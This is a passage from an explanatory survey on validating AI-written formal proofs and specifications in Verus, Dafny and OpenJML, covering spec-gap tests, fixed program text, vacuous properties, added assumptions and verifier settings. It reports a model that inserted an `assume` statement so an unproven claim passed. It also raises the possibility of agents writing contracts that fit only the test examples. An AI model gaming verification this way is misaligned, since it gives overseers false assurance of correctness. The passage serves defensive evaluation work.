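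Small examples can also show whether a contract is strong enough for other code to use. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) had agents write short programs that call a verified algorithm on a fixed input and then prove the expected result from the algorithm's contract. A person can easily check that sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], even if the general definition of sorting is hard to read.

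These tests found gaps in the contracts for 8 of 52 textbook algorithms that agents had verified. The contract for inserting an item into a hash table allowed the method to report failure every time, even when the table had space. The contract for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect the points of a network, didn't require the result to connect them. Small tests can still miss errors on other inputs. An agent that sees the tests could also write a contract that works only for those examples, though the researchers had not observed this.

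### What has to stay fixed for a pass to count

Before accepting a pass, somebody needs to check four things: the program text, the target property, any added assumptions and the verifier itself.

The checked program must match the original, apart from the permitted annotations. Silva and colleagues rebuild each file from the original source and compare everything outside the marked regions byte by byte. A tool can also prevent the model from editing the program. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proofs about distributed systems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The model returns only the body of the proof, and the tool inserts it into the unchanged file.

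The property being proved must also be the original one, and it must require some proof. Strelbytska and colleagues translated thousands of properties into Verus and discarded those that were trivial or vacuous. A conventional program produced 145 of these, and a language model produced 1,235. One way to find trivial tasks is to run the verifier with an empty proof. If verification succeeds, the task does not test whether a model can write a proof.

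Added assumptions can make a proof worthless. Verus and Dafny both let a programmer tell the verifier to accept a statement without proof, for example with an `assume` statement. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. The model was supposed to prove that if the loop completes, every number is below the limit. Instead, it put that claim in an `assume` statement after the loop, and Verus accepted the function. A search for such statements should also cover axioms and functions whose bodies the verifier skips.

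Contradictory preconditions need a separate test, because they contain no suspicious keyword. Silva and colleagues add the statement "assert false" at the end of their check. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other. A failed proof doesn't rule out a contradiction, because the solver may have missed it, but a concrete input that satisfies the precondition does.

A proof depends on the verifier's soundness, version and settings. Misu and colleagues ran OpenJML with arithmetic that ignores overflow, so their accepted contracts may fail for very large numbers. When they rechecked 100 accepted specifications with FormalBench's settings, 45 no longer verified. They also excluded 64 answers that OpenJML had marked as verified while reporting an internal error.
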